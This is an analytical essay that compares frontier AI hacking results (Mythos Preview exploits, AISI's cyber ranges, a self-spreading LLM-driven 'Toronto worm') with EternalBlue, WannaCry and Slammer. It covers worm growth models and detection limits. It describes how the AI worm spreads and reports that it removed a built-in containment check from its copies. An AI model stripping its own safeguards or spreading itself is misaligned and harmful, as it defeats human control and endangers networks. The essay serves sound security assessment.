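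The result closest to EternalBlue is an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for the file-sharing service in FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers. It gives an attacker anywhere on the network complete control of the machine, with no password and no action by a user. Halstead and Righetti find that it meets all their criteria except reach, because FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of the world's servers. They also mention eight sets of exploits that raise an attacker's permissions to system level on fully hardened Windows machines. Windows has plenty of reach, but these exploits only help an attacker who can already run code on the machine.

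| Exploit | No user action? | Runs code remotely? | Administrator rights or higher? | Over 10 million systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue (NSA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 400 million |
| FreeBSD (Mythos Preview) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windows (Mythos Preview) | Not applicable | No, needs access first | Yes | Probably |
| Firefox (Mythos Preview) | No, a real victim would have to open a web page | Only with the sandbox removed | No | Not shown |

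The FreeBSD exploit works on few machines, which greatly limits the damage it could do, since a worm that used it would soon run out of targets. This matters less as evidence of skill, because a flaw doesn't become easier to exploit when fewer people run the software. But more people look for flaws in Windows than in FreeBSD, so the easy ones in Windows have probably already been found, and the FreeBSD exploit doesn't show that the model could do the same there.

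The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found are more impressive as discoveries than as ways to break in. Carlini and colleagues describe three of them at length. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it lets an attacker crash the machine but not control it. Another had been in a popular video program for 16 years, and the researchers think it would be hard to exploit. The third was in software that keeps virtual machines apart, and the model tried but failed to write a working exploit for it. Anthropic says it has thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but they may not all give an attacker a way in.

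The model's speed with known flaws may matter more for worms. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports on a test with flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows that became public in January and February, after the model's training data ended. Turning such a flaw into an exploit had usually taken weeks. Halstead and Righetti add that the model wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable. Almost no machines would be protected against a worm that appeared on the same day as a patch. However, some of the flaws in this test would not suit a worm, and not every round of patches includes a flaw of EternalBlue's quality.

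### How far outsiders have checked these results

Nearly everything above comes from Anthropic, which built the model. The company had an interest in a striking result, but it also had reason to be careful, since software makers would examine any flaw it reported to them. At the time of publication, vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic could not describe the rest, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents about them. When it later releases a document, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had it in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint does not show whether the document's contents are any good.

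Anthropic also paid outside security contractors to review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. This is decent evidence that the reports are sound, but it provides little evidence about the exploits, which the contractors did not rate.

It is also unclear how much human expertise went into the results. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found almost all the flaws without help after a one-paragraph request, and Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Halstead and Righetti warn that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced the published results. Both accounts can be true, because an expert who picks a promising target and discards the failures contributes to the result even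 without touching the exploit.

Another problem with tests on known flaws is that the model may have read about them in training. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview old flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. Anthropic now puts more weight on zero-days because a new flaw can't have been in the training data.

The most thorough outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which assesses exploit writing and flaw finding separately. For exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Two newer benchmarks contributed a lot to the gap. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser's code engine, with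 the usual protections on, and scores each exploit by how many of 16 abilities it gains. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from several kinds of software, with the protections off, and counts only exploits that can run any code.

The index isn't entirely independent, since some of the scores come from the developers and one of the benchmarks is Anthropic's own. It also compares models with other models, so a model can be seven months ahead of other AI systems and still be worse than a good human exploit writer.

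Epoch found a much weaker case for a leap in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after they got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so the organisations were also searching far harder, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a small and very heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though curl's developers had already run several other AI tools on the code. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite security researchers, but noted that it had found no new kinds of flaw.

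Epoch AI concludes that the model may be about as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already close. That seems right. The relevant skill for a comparison with EternalBlue is writing exploits, and there is good public evidence that the model is much better at this than earlier models. However, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed the FreeBSD exploit, which is the result closest to the human standard.

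### Moving through a network

The UK's AISI tests the third task on cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its best-known range, The Last Ones, which simulates a company's internal network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. The model gets a standard set of security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

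AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its token budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

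AISI reported that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a clearer sign of improvement, because the earlier version had never got past the ordinary office computers in that range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result.

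The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. It had no defenders watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted the route that the model was supposed to find. The model started inside the network, so the range did not test what EternalBlue did best, getting into a machine from outside. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

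### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does valuable commercial research and has three separately administered groups of Windows machines. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, and every machine runs automated protection software. Most importantly, AISI did not deliberately include a route for attackers. The model began with a network connection but no login details, and had to obtain the credentials of the main administrator account in the research group.

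On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it could consistently take over AISI's earlier simulated networks. AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved for much longer. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

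GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

The models had to work out for themselves where the network was weak. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work, none of which a worm such as WannaCry can do. AISI had not seen models behave this way on its earlier ranges.

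Several conditions still favoured the attacker. The protection software ran automatically, but nobody was there to respond to its alerts. A group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, was off because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The machines also lacked the most recent patches. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were disabled too. That is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but it means the result doesn't describe the public version.

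AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services straight away. The models still had to defeat those services, which were the well-defended part of the network. But they skipped the stage that most resembles a worm's arrival from the internet, so neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has properly tested that stage.

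Other features of the range make it hard to say how the models would do against a real company. It was small, had no real users, and did not use the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. It also had none of the forgotten old machines that make many real networks easy to enter. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the range may be more secure than many business networks. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

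The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but they could do worse against a real network, which may have defenders.

The result also doesn't rank Astra against Mythos, because the two companies' models have faced different ranges and AISI has not yet announced results on Zero Energy for any developer's model except OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine nonetheless describes the OpenAI models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths.

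### What would count as beating the reference malware

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours to take over one network. WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems in less than half that time. The comparison has some merit, but it mixes two kinds of intrusion. WannaCry used one very effective exploit against a very large number of systems with the same vulnerability, while the AI model could work on breaking into a system it had never seen. An AI system could therefore outdo the malware by writing a better exploit, breaking into more kinds of system, or doing either with fewer resources.

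The clearest case would be a new elite exploit that meets all four criteria on current, fully patched software and uses a flaw nobody had reported. People could choose the target and supply the computers, but they could not point the system to the flaw or fix the code it writes. The software's maker could confirm that the exploit works without publishing it. No public result meets this standard yet. The FreeBSD exploit comes closest, but it needs outside confirmation and a more widely used target.

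Such an exploit would be as powerful as EternalBlue and probably harder to produce. An AI system that produced just one would only match the best people working today, who made about five known elite exploits in 2025. To beat them at this task, a system would have to produce elite exploits more often, or find them in software where skilled people had searched hard and failed.

AI systems may already have more varied ways into a machine than any human-written worm. The Morris worm had a few, EternalRocks carried seven leaked tools, and Stuxnet used six or seven exploits, depending on the source. The worm that Guan and colleagues built has no fixed set of attacks. The Zero Energy runs show that the best models can devise their own attacks against fairly strong defences, though they worked from outside the network and not as part of a worm.

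The right measure of variety is the number of different systems an attacker can enter. The number of exploits can be misleading, as the 181 for Firefox show. Patches have made nearly all the exploits in old worms useless, so the human side would need a collection of exploits that still work, or a team allowed to write new ones. It is much less obvious that today's AI systems would beat that opponent.

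The AI figures look best on cost, but cost is also the easiest to misread. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost less than $50, but that was one of a thousand runs that cost nearly $20,000 in total. The total is the fair figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, though the runs also found several dozen other problems. The model built one of its Linux exploits in under a day for less than $2,000, but it started from a flaw that was already public, and the exploit only raised the permissions of someone who already had access.

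None of these should be compared with the $250,000 to $1.3 million that EternalBlue may have cost, because none of them bought an equally powerful exploit. A fair comparison would use exploits of equal power and include the cost of every failed attempt on both sides, as well as the wages of the people who set up the AI's search and checked its findings. If an AI system produced an elite exploit for $25,000 with all of that included, it would have been at least ten times cheaper than the NSA's analysts, even if its exploit was no better than theirs.

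## Propagation: how fast and how far it spreads

Worms differ in how fast they spread and in how many machines they can eventually reach. The fastest human-written worms spread across the internet in minutes, but each could enter only machines with particular flaws. The AI worm with the most detailed published results spreads very slowly but can enter many kinds of machine.

### The standard growth model

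The usual model of worm growth is an epidemic model. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001.

Suppose that N machines on the internet are vulnerable and that the worm has infected a share a of them. Let K be the number of machines that one copy of the worm can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. Later, a share a of the vulnerable machines that a copy finds already have the worm, so the copy infects only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. There are Na copies, and together they infect Na × K(1 − a) machines per hour. Dividing by N gives the rate at which the infected share grows:

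da/dt = K a(1 − a)

At the start, a is close to zero and 1 − a is close to 1, so the growth rate is roughly Ka. This is exponential growth. After t hours the infected share is e^(Kt) times what it was, and it has doubled when e^(Kt) = 2. The early doubling time is therefore ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. As the worm runs out of new machines, the factor 1 − a shrinks and growth slows. The full solution is an S-shaped curve:

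a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. A worm that starts from one machine needs about log₂ N doublings to reach that point, which is 20 for a million machines and only three or four more for ten million. At a given K, a much larger population therefore takes only slightly longer to infect.

For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, K is the number of addresses it tries per hour multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. A worm that tries 10 addresses per second, with 300,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion possible addresses, should have a K of about 2.5 per hour. Staniford and colleagues simulated such a worm and fitted a K of 2.6 per hour.

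The model assumes that every infected machine attacks at the same rate, that the worm picks its targets at random, that no firewall blocks it, and that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real network, but the model's curve fitted Code Red's growth reasonably well.

### Code Red and Slammer

Staniford and colleagues estimated a K of 1.8 per hour for Code Red's first day of rapid growth, or a doubling time of about 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) cites the usual figure of 37 minutes and a total of more than 359,000 infected machines. It isn't clear why the estimates differ, but by either one the worm doubled roughly every half hour.

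Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, and started again on 1 August, this time with a K of only about 0.7 per hour. The program had not changed, so the slower growth implied that slightly less than 40% as many machines were vulnerable as before. Owners had apparently patched the rest in 11 days. Patching therefore slows a worm as well as limiting how far it can spread.

An earlier version of Code Red had hardly spread because every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. New infections added almost nothing to the search, and the worm grew linearly instead of exponentially. Its author had to release a corrected version six days after researchers first saw the faulty one.

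Moore and colleagues found that Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Their monitors recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because some copies never probed the monitored networks. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a technical report by the same researchers (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second.

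The report also gives Slammer's K as 7 per minute and wrongly equates this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. A K of 7 per minute gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds, and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds requires a K of about 4.9. The two figures match only if 1/K, the average time one copy takes to infect one more machine, is used as the doubling time. The number of infected machines would more than double in that time, because the new copies start attacking as well.

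A rough calculation favours the 8.5-second doubling time. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy tried an average of about 4,000 addresses per second during the early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that gives a K of about 4.2 per minute and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The number of vulnerable machines was probably somewhat higher, which would bring the doubling time closer to 8.5 seconds.

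At that rate, the model predicts that Slammer would infect half of 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes 20 seconds and 90% of them within another half minute. In reality, Slammer slowed down after about three minutes, when its copies were together trying 55 million addresses per second and parts of the internet had no bandwidth left for more.

Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte message, which could infect a machine without waiting for a reply. Code Red was about ten times larger and had to open a connection to each address first, so it spent most of its time waiting for machines that never answered. Network delays therefore limited Code Red's speed, while Slammer's depended only on how much data an infected machine could send. Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator meant that any single copy could try only part of the internet, but this barely mattered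 because different copies covered different parts.

Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then the worm had long since infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues also point out that such speed puts less popular software at risk. A worm that tries random addresses rarely finds a machine running a program that is installed on only 20,000 machines, but one as fast as Slammer could infect all of them in under an hour.

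### The limit on speed

Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had worked out how to make worms faster. They simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm similar to Code Red took many hours to infect nearly all of them, and one that tried addresses ten times as fast took less than an hour. When the faster worm also started with a list of likely targets and its copies avoided trying the same addresses, it took about 15 minutes. They estimated that a "flash worm", which starts with a nearly complete list of vulnerable machines, could infect almost all of them in under 30 seconds.

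This estimate was far too cautious. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated a flash version of Slammer using measured internet delays and transmission rates from infected machines. The simulated worm infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. A worm that had to open a connection to each machine, as Code Red did, would take 1.3 seconds.

A worm can't go much faster than this, because data takes time to travel. The average delay between two machines was 103 milliseconds and the simulated worm spread in two steps, so about 200 of its 510 milliseconds were travel time that no improvement to the program could remove. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, found that a better schedule for sending out the copies made a million-machine worm nearly twice as fast. That would cut the time to slightly more than a quarter of a second,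 close to the travel time alone.

These are simulations, and nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild when the 2004 paper appeared. The simulated worm also had advantages that a real one might lack: an exploit small enough for one message, a starting machine with an excellent connection, and an accurate list of a million vulnerable machines. Such lists go out of date, and if a machine near the start of the sequence turns out not to be vulnerable, the worm also misses all the machines that machine was supposed to infect.

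An AI system might help with the exploit or the list of targets, but it has little room to improve how the worm spreads. Slammer was too fast for any human response in 2003, and a human design published the next year comes within a fraction of a second of the physical limit. An AI-written worm that beat Slammer's time would therefore not be superhumanly fast in any interesting sense.

There is much more room to improve reach. In the growth model, the infected share approaches 1, but this counts only the machines that the worm's exploits work on. Slammer ran out of targets at around 75,000 because so few machines had the flaw it used. Human authors have tried to get around this limit by giving a worm several ways to spread. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, used at least five methods, including email, shared folders and backdoors left by an earlier worm, but it could not develop new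 methods.

### The Toronto worm

The Toronto worm that Guan and colleagues built can work out new ways to break into computers as it spreads. It runs on an unmodified open-weight language model from 2025, which anyone can download and run.

Small models like this one are bad at hacking by themselves. They repeat failed attacks, lose track of passwords they found earlier and write code with syntax errors. The worm therefore runs the model inside a program, known as a harness, that breaks each attack into stages, records what the worm has found, and supplies relevant technical notes and ready-made tools for routine jobs. The worm looks for other machines, tries to identify a weakness in one of them, breaks in, gains administrator rights and starts a new copy of itself there. The copies share stolen passwords and avoid attacking the same target at the same time. If one copy fails to get into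 a machine, another can try later in a different way.

The test network had 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness. Some of these were published software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were ordinary mistakes such as a default password or a badly configured service. Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm on one attacking machine and lasted seven days, with no human help.

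On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long, and the average was about five.

Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are only 70% of its 33 machines. The 73.8% comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities the worm identified. Their figure for copying, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines, so the comparable figure is 70%.

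The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts. The researchers report that it succeeded at exploitation in 44% of all attempts, but their results for the individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% may leave out attempts in which the worm never identified the weakness, since 44% of 82% is about 36%, close to the 34%. Once the worm had taken over a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time.

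In 66% of failed exploits, the worm had found the weakness and chosen a suitable technique but then made a coding error, such as misplacing a quotation mark. Success rates varied widely between machines. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on one machine, but in only one of 54 attempts on a machine with the flaw that attackers used to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It made up for much of this unreliability because it could keep trying for a week.

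Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, helped by documents in its library. For two of the three flaws, a single document with public exploit instructions was enough. The worm can therefore use new information without retraining, although it was following instructions that people had published. Attackers had exploited the third flaw within 10 hours of its disclosure without an AI worm.

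### How slow it was

Going from one machine to 20.4 in seven days takes about 4.3 doublings, or one every 39 hours. The same crude method gives WannaCry a doubling time of about 24 minutes, if it started from one machine and infected 230,000 in seven hours.

| Worm | Setting | Machines infected | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Internet, 2003 | At least 75,000 | About 8.5 seconds, early on |
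| Code Red | Internet, 2001 | More than 359,000 | 23 or 37 minutes, early on |
| WannaCry | Internet, 2017 | About 230,000 | About 24 minutes, averaged over seven hours |
| Toronto worm | Test network of 33 machines | 20.4 on average | About 39 hours, averaged over seven days |

On these figures, the Toronto worm was about 16,000 times slower than Slammer and about 60 times slower than Code Red, using the usual figure of 37 minutes for Code Red. It needed hundreds of calls to the language model for each target, while Slammer needed one message. The 39-hour figure is a poor estimate of how fast the worm would grow at first on a large network, but the difference is so large that the exact numbers hardly matter.

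One reason is that the worm soon ran short of new machines. A network of 33 machines allows only about five doublings, so the average includes a long period in which the worm was stuck on the hardest targets. The growth model accounts for the shrinking number of targets, and fitting it to the same two points gives an early doubling time of about 30 hours. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and fitting the model to that point gives about 24 hours.

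Even these corrected figures wrongly assume that growth was exponential at the start. Guan and colleagues report that it was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so no single doubling time describes it. Spreading to half the network in five days means infecting about three machines a day. At that steady rate, the worm would go from one machine to two in about eight hours but take more than two and a half days to go from eight to 16.

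The linear growth may be a result of the experimental setup. Exponential growth requires each new copy to add to the worm's power to attack. In these runs, all the copies shared a fixed pool of graphics processors that the researchers provided, so a new copy gave the worm another place to attack from but no extra computing power. If the processors were the bottleneck, a worm that gained more of them as it spread could speed up. However, a real worm starting with one processor might be slower at first, because the pool gave each run about as much computing power as a worm would have after capturing several suitable machines.

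A run that the researchers excluded from their results shows how much the speed depends on luck. They had accidentally packaged a file containing the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. The researchers tried to shut it down but missed one copy, which used the same passwords to spread across the network again. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to move between machines, so human-written malware can have this advantage too.

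### What adaptation adds

EternalBlue is a good way to compare the two kinds of worm, because one machine on the Toronto network had the flaw it exploits. The AI worm gained control of that machine in only 8 of 30 attempts, and in at least seven of the 15 runs it never did. WannaCry spread almost entirely through EternalBlue, and very quickly. On a network of 33 unpatched Windows machines from 2017, it would almost certainly have infected every machine long before the AI worm had taken its second or third. On the Toronto network, though, EternalBlue would have let WannaCry into only one of the 33 machines.

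A human-written worm with exploits for all the published flaws on the network would be a fairer comparison than WannaCry. Guan and colleagues did not test one, but they report that ten of the 33 machines had a published flaw that would let an attacker in from outside. Breaking into the others required a password, a configuration mistake or a flaw in a program specific to that machine. A worm that relied only on perfect exploits for the published flaws would have reached at most 10 machines, about half the AI worm's 20.4. It could have reached more if its author had also programmed it to reuse stolen passwords and try default ones. The AI worm's advantage in reach is probably real, but it may be smaller than the comparison with WannaCry suggests.

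The AI worm also solved some problems that the researchers had not foreseen. They had included a safety check to stop it from running outside the laboratory, but a bug in the check made new copies shut down on certain operating systems. On several occasions the worm read the error message, found the check and removed it from the new copy, which then ran. Other barriers that the worm could not alter kept it inside the test network. The first version of Code Red had a bug that limited its spread just as badly, and it stayed broken until a person fixed it. These incidents are only anecdotes, but no worm with fixed instructions could have repaired its copies this way.

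### A deliberately vulnerable network

The researchers had put a weakness in every machine on the test network. A real company has many machines with no easy way in, and a worm would waste much of its time on them. The test network also ran no antivirus or other defensive software, and every machine could connect to every other. On at least two machines, the researchers gave the worm login details for an ordinary account, so it only had to gain higher permissions. A critic can therefore fairly say that 62% is very weak evidence of how much of a real network the worm would take.

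Guan and colleagues accept most of this. They call the density of weak machines artificial and the network's open layout a worst case. They say they wanted to test whether the worm could reason about different weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones or survive against defenders. They took the weaknesses from standard catalogues of flaws and techniques that attackers use. They also argue that their main finding, that a worm can combine generating attacks with copying itself and using stolen computing power, does not depend on how well this version performed.

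The reply is valid for the claim that such a worm is possible, but not for the figures on how fast and how far it spread. Many people had doubted that a model small enough to run on one graphics processor could do any of this, and a test on a deliberately weak network is enough to show that it can. But if only one machine in ten had a weakness, the worm would have to examine about ten machines for each one it could enter. Each examination takes many calls to the model, so the worm's growth could be several times slower than in the test. The worm also made no attempt to hide, and a week gives defenders a long time to notice it.

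### Copying without breaking in

Several earlier studies tested whether an AI system could copy itself at all. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could do so. The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves and had provided the place to do it, so the test was less like a worm than the title suggests. Success under these conditions shows that a system can install software and fix problems along the way, but not that it would choose to copy itself or could break into a machine to do so.

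Guan and colleagues similarly argue that studies of this kind show that self-replication is an emerging ability, but do not test whether an AI system can spread by breaking into different kinds of machines.

Copying is still an obstacle. The model in the Toronto worm kept making errors when it tried to install itself on machines that lacked the software it needed. The researchers solved this by writing tools for installation, and the worm's 88% success rate at copying was measured with those tools in use. The model handled the problems the tools could not, such as missing permissions or failed installations. Part of the worm's ability to spread therefore comes from human programmers, as it does in any other worm.

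### The computing power an AI worm needs

Slammer could run on any machine it could infect. An AI worm also needs somewhere to run a language model, and this is the greatest practical difference between the two. The Toronto worm's model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model that filled that memory would be about 200 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it to another machine would take about 11 minutes at one gigabit per second and nearly two hours at 100 megabits per second.

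Most computers could not run the model even if the worm sent it to them. Guan and colleagues therefore let the worm infect machines without sending them the model. A copy on a printer or an ordinary office computer sends its questions to a machine with a suitable processor, then carries out the answers. This lets the worm spread to almost any machine, but it needs enough suitable processors somewhere in the chain.

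Suitable processors are common, but much less so than ordinary computers. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia, the largest maker, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, and that most of them could hold the model. They based this on $472 billion of revenue and prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, but those figures give 12 to 19 million. Both ranges are far below the 400 million Windows computers that were once vulnerable to EternalBlue. Many of the processors are also probably in large data centres rather than on office networks like the one the experiment imitated.

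The experiment only partly tested whether the worm could capture its own computing power. The researchers had 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put the processors in a shared pool outside the test network. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have their own graphics processors, but in the main runs they did not, and the worm never had to install the model on a machine it had captured.

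In a separate test of this step, the researchers gave the worm the administrator passwords for the five machines, which now had real processors. It installed and started a working model in 69% of 32 attempts. Copying only the worm, without the model, succeeded in 94%. Neither experiment tested the full cycle, in which the worm breaks in, installs its own model and uses that model to attack the next machine. We can reasonably infer from the two results that it could do so at least some of the time, but a complete run would be better evidence.

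The supply of processors could determine how fast such a worm grows. If one machine in a hundred had a suitable processor and the worm installed its model on 69% of those, it would have to take over about 145 machines, on average, for each processor it added. At the Toronto worm's pace of about three machines a day, it would need well over a month to gain its second processor, unless it looked specifically for machines that had one. On the test network, where five of the 33 machines had suitable processors, it would need to take over only about 10 machines for each processor.

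Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. Older worms had the same advantage, without the delay of running a model. Faster processors and more efficient models will reduce that delay, but an AI worm is unlikely to come anywhere near Slammer's speed while it has to reason about each target separately. A worm that worked out an attack once and reused it on every similar machine could be much faster, since it would behave like a conventional worm between discoveries.

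The need to carry a model also means that the AI systems with the best results at breaking into networks are not the ones that can spread most easily. The OpenAI models that solved the Zero Energy range run on servers the company controls. A worm could query such a model, perhaps through stolen accounts, but it would lose the model as soon as the company noticed and cut off access. The Toronto researchers wanted to show that no company could stop their worm this way, so they avoided commercial services and had to use a model that often got its quotation marks wrong.

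## Evasion: how long it stays undetected

Evasion is harder to measure than speed because it depends on who is looking. Slammer's doubling time is the same whoever is watching, but malware that one antivirus product or security team misses may be obvious to another. The Toronto worm ran for a week on a network where nobody was looking for it, so those runs don't show how well it could hide.

### Why no detector is perfect

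A perfect detector would provide a fixed standard, but Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no such program can exist. His argument supposes that one does and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program D can read any other program and always say correctly whether it is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs.
2. Someone then writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
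3. If D calls CV a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
4. If D says that CV is not a virus, CV infects other programs, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so no program can identify every virus without error. The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

Watching what a program does, rather than reading its code, doesn't avoid the problem, because viruses use the same computer services as legitimate programs. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns programmers' code into a program that runs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, but it does this only when given certain inputs. A detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which the argument above shows can't be done without error. Cohen used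 a similar contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, even when both are versions of one virus. Capturing a copy of malware that rewrites itself therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise the next version.

This result rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that catches nearly all the malware people actually write. A detector could even catch every virus if it also raised some false alarms. (One that flags every program does this, although it would be useless.) Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility doesn't make detection hopeless, and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice.

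Cohen pointed out that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but that no detector catches every virus. Calling an AI-written program "undetectable" therefore means little without naming the detectors that failed to find it.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of runs in which the defender detects the program. That share depends on how long the runs last, since a program that goes undetected for a day may be detected within a month.

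Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its discovery. An average dwell time can be misleading because it leaves out the runs that ended before anyone found the program. For example, if defenders find a program on the second day in three runs out of ten and never find it in the other seven, the average is two days, even though the program stayed hidden in most runs.

The chance of remaining undetected after t days avoids this problem, because it counts every run. If the chance of detection is the same each day, h, then:

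S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a constant 2% chance of detection per day, a program has about a 55% chance of staying undetected for 30 days but less than a 0.1% chance of staying undetected for a year. In practice, the daily chance may rise as the program spreads, or jump when a security company publishes a description of it.

Testers also have to decide what counts as detection. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which pits AI attackers against an AI defender, measures the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. This is a reasonable measure of how visible an attack is, but it can start and end earlier than dwell time. The first observable action may come before any machine is compromised, and a log entry doesn't help if nobody acts on it.

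### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose testers run two worms 20 times each for 30 days. One is an old worm that sends little traffic, and the other is newly written and constantly contacts other machines. Detector A compares files with known malware, and detector B looks for unusual network traffic. The numbers below are invented.

| Program | Detector | Runs detected | Median dwell time | Chance of remaining undetected after 30 days |
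|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, quiet worm | A (files) | 18 of 20 | 1 day | 10% |
| New, busy worm | A (files) | 4 of 20 | More than 30 days | 80% |
| Old, quiet worm | B (traffic) | 6 of 20 | More than 30 days | 70% |
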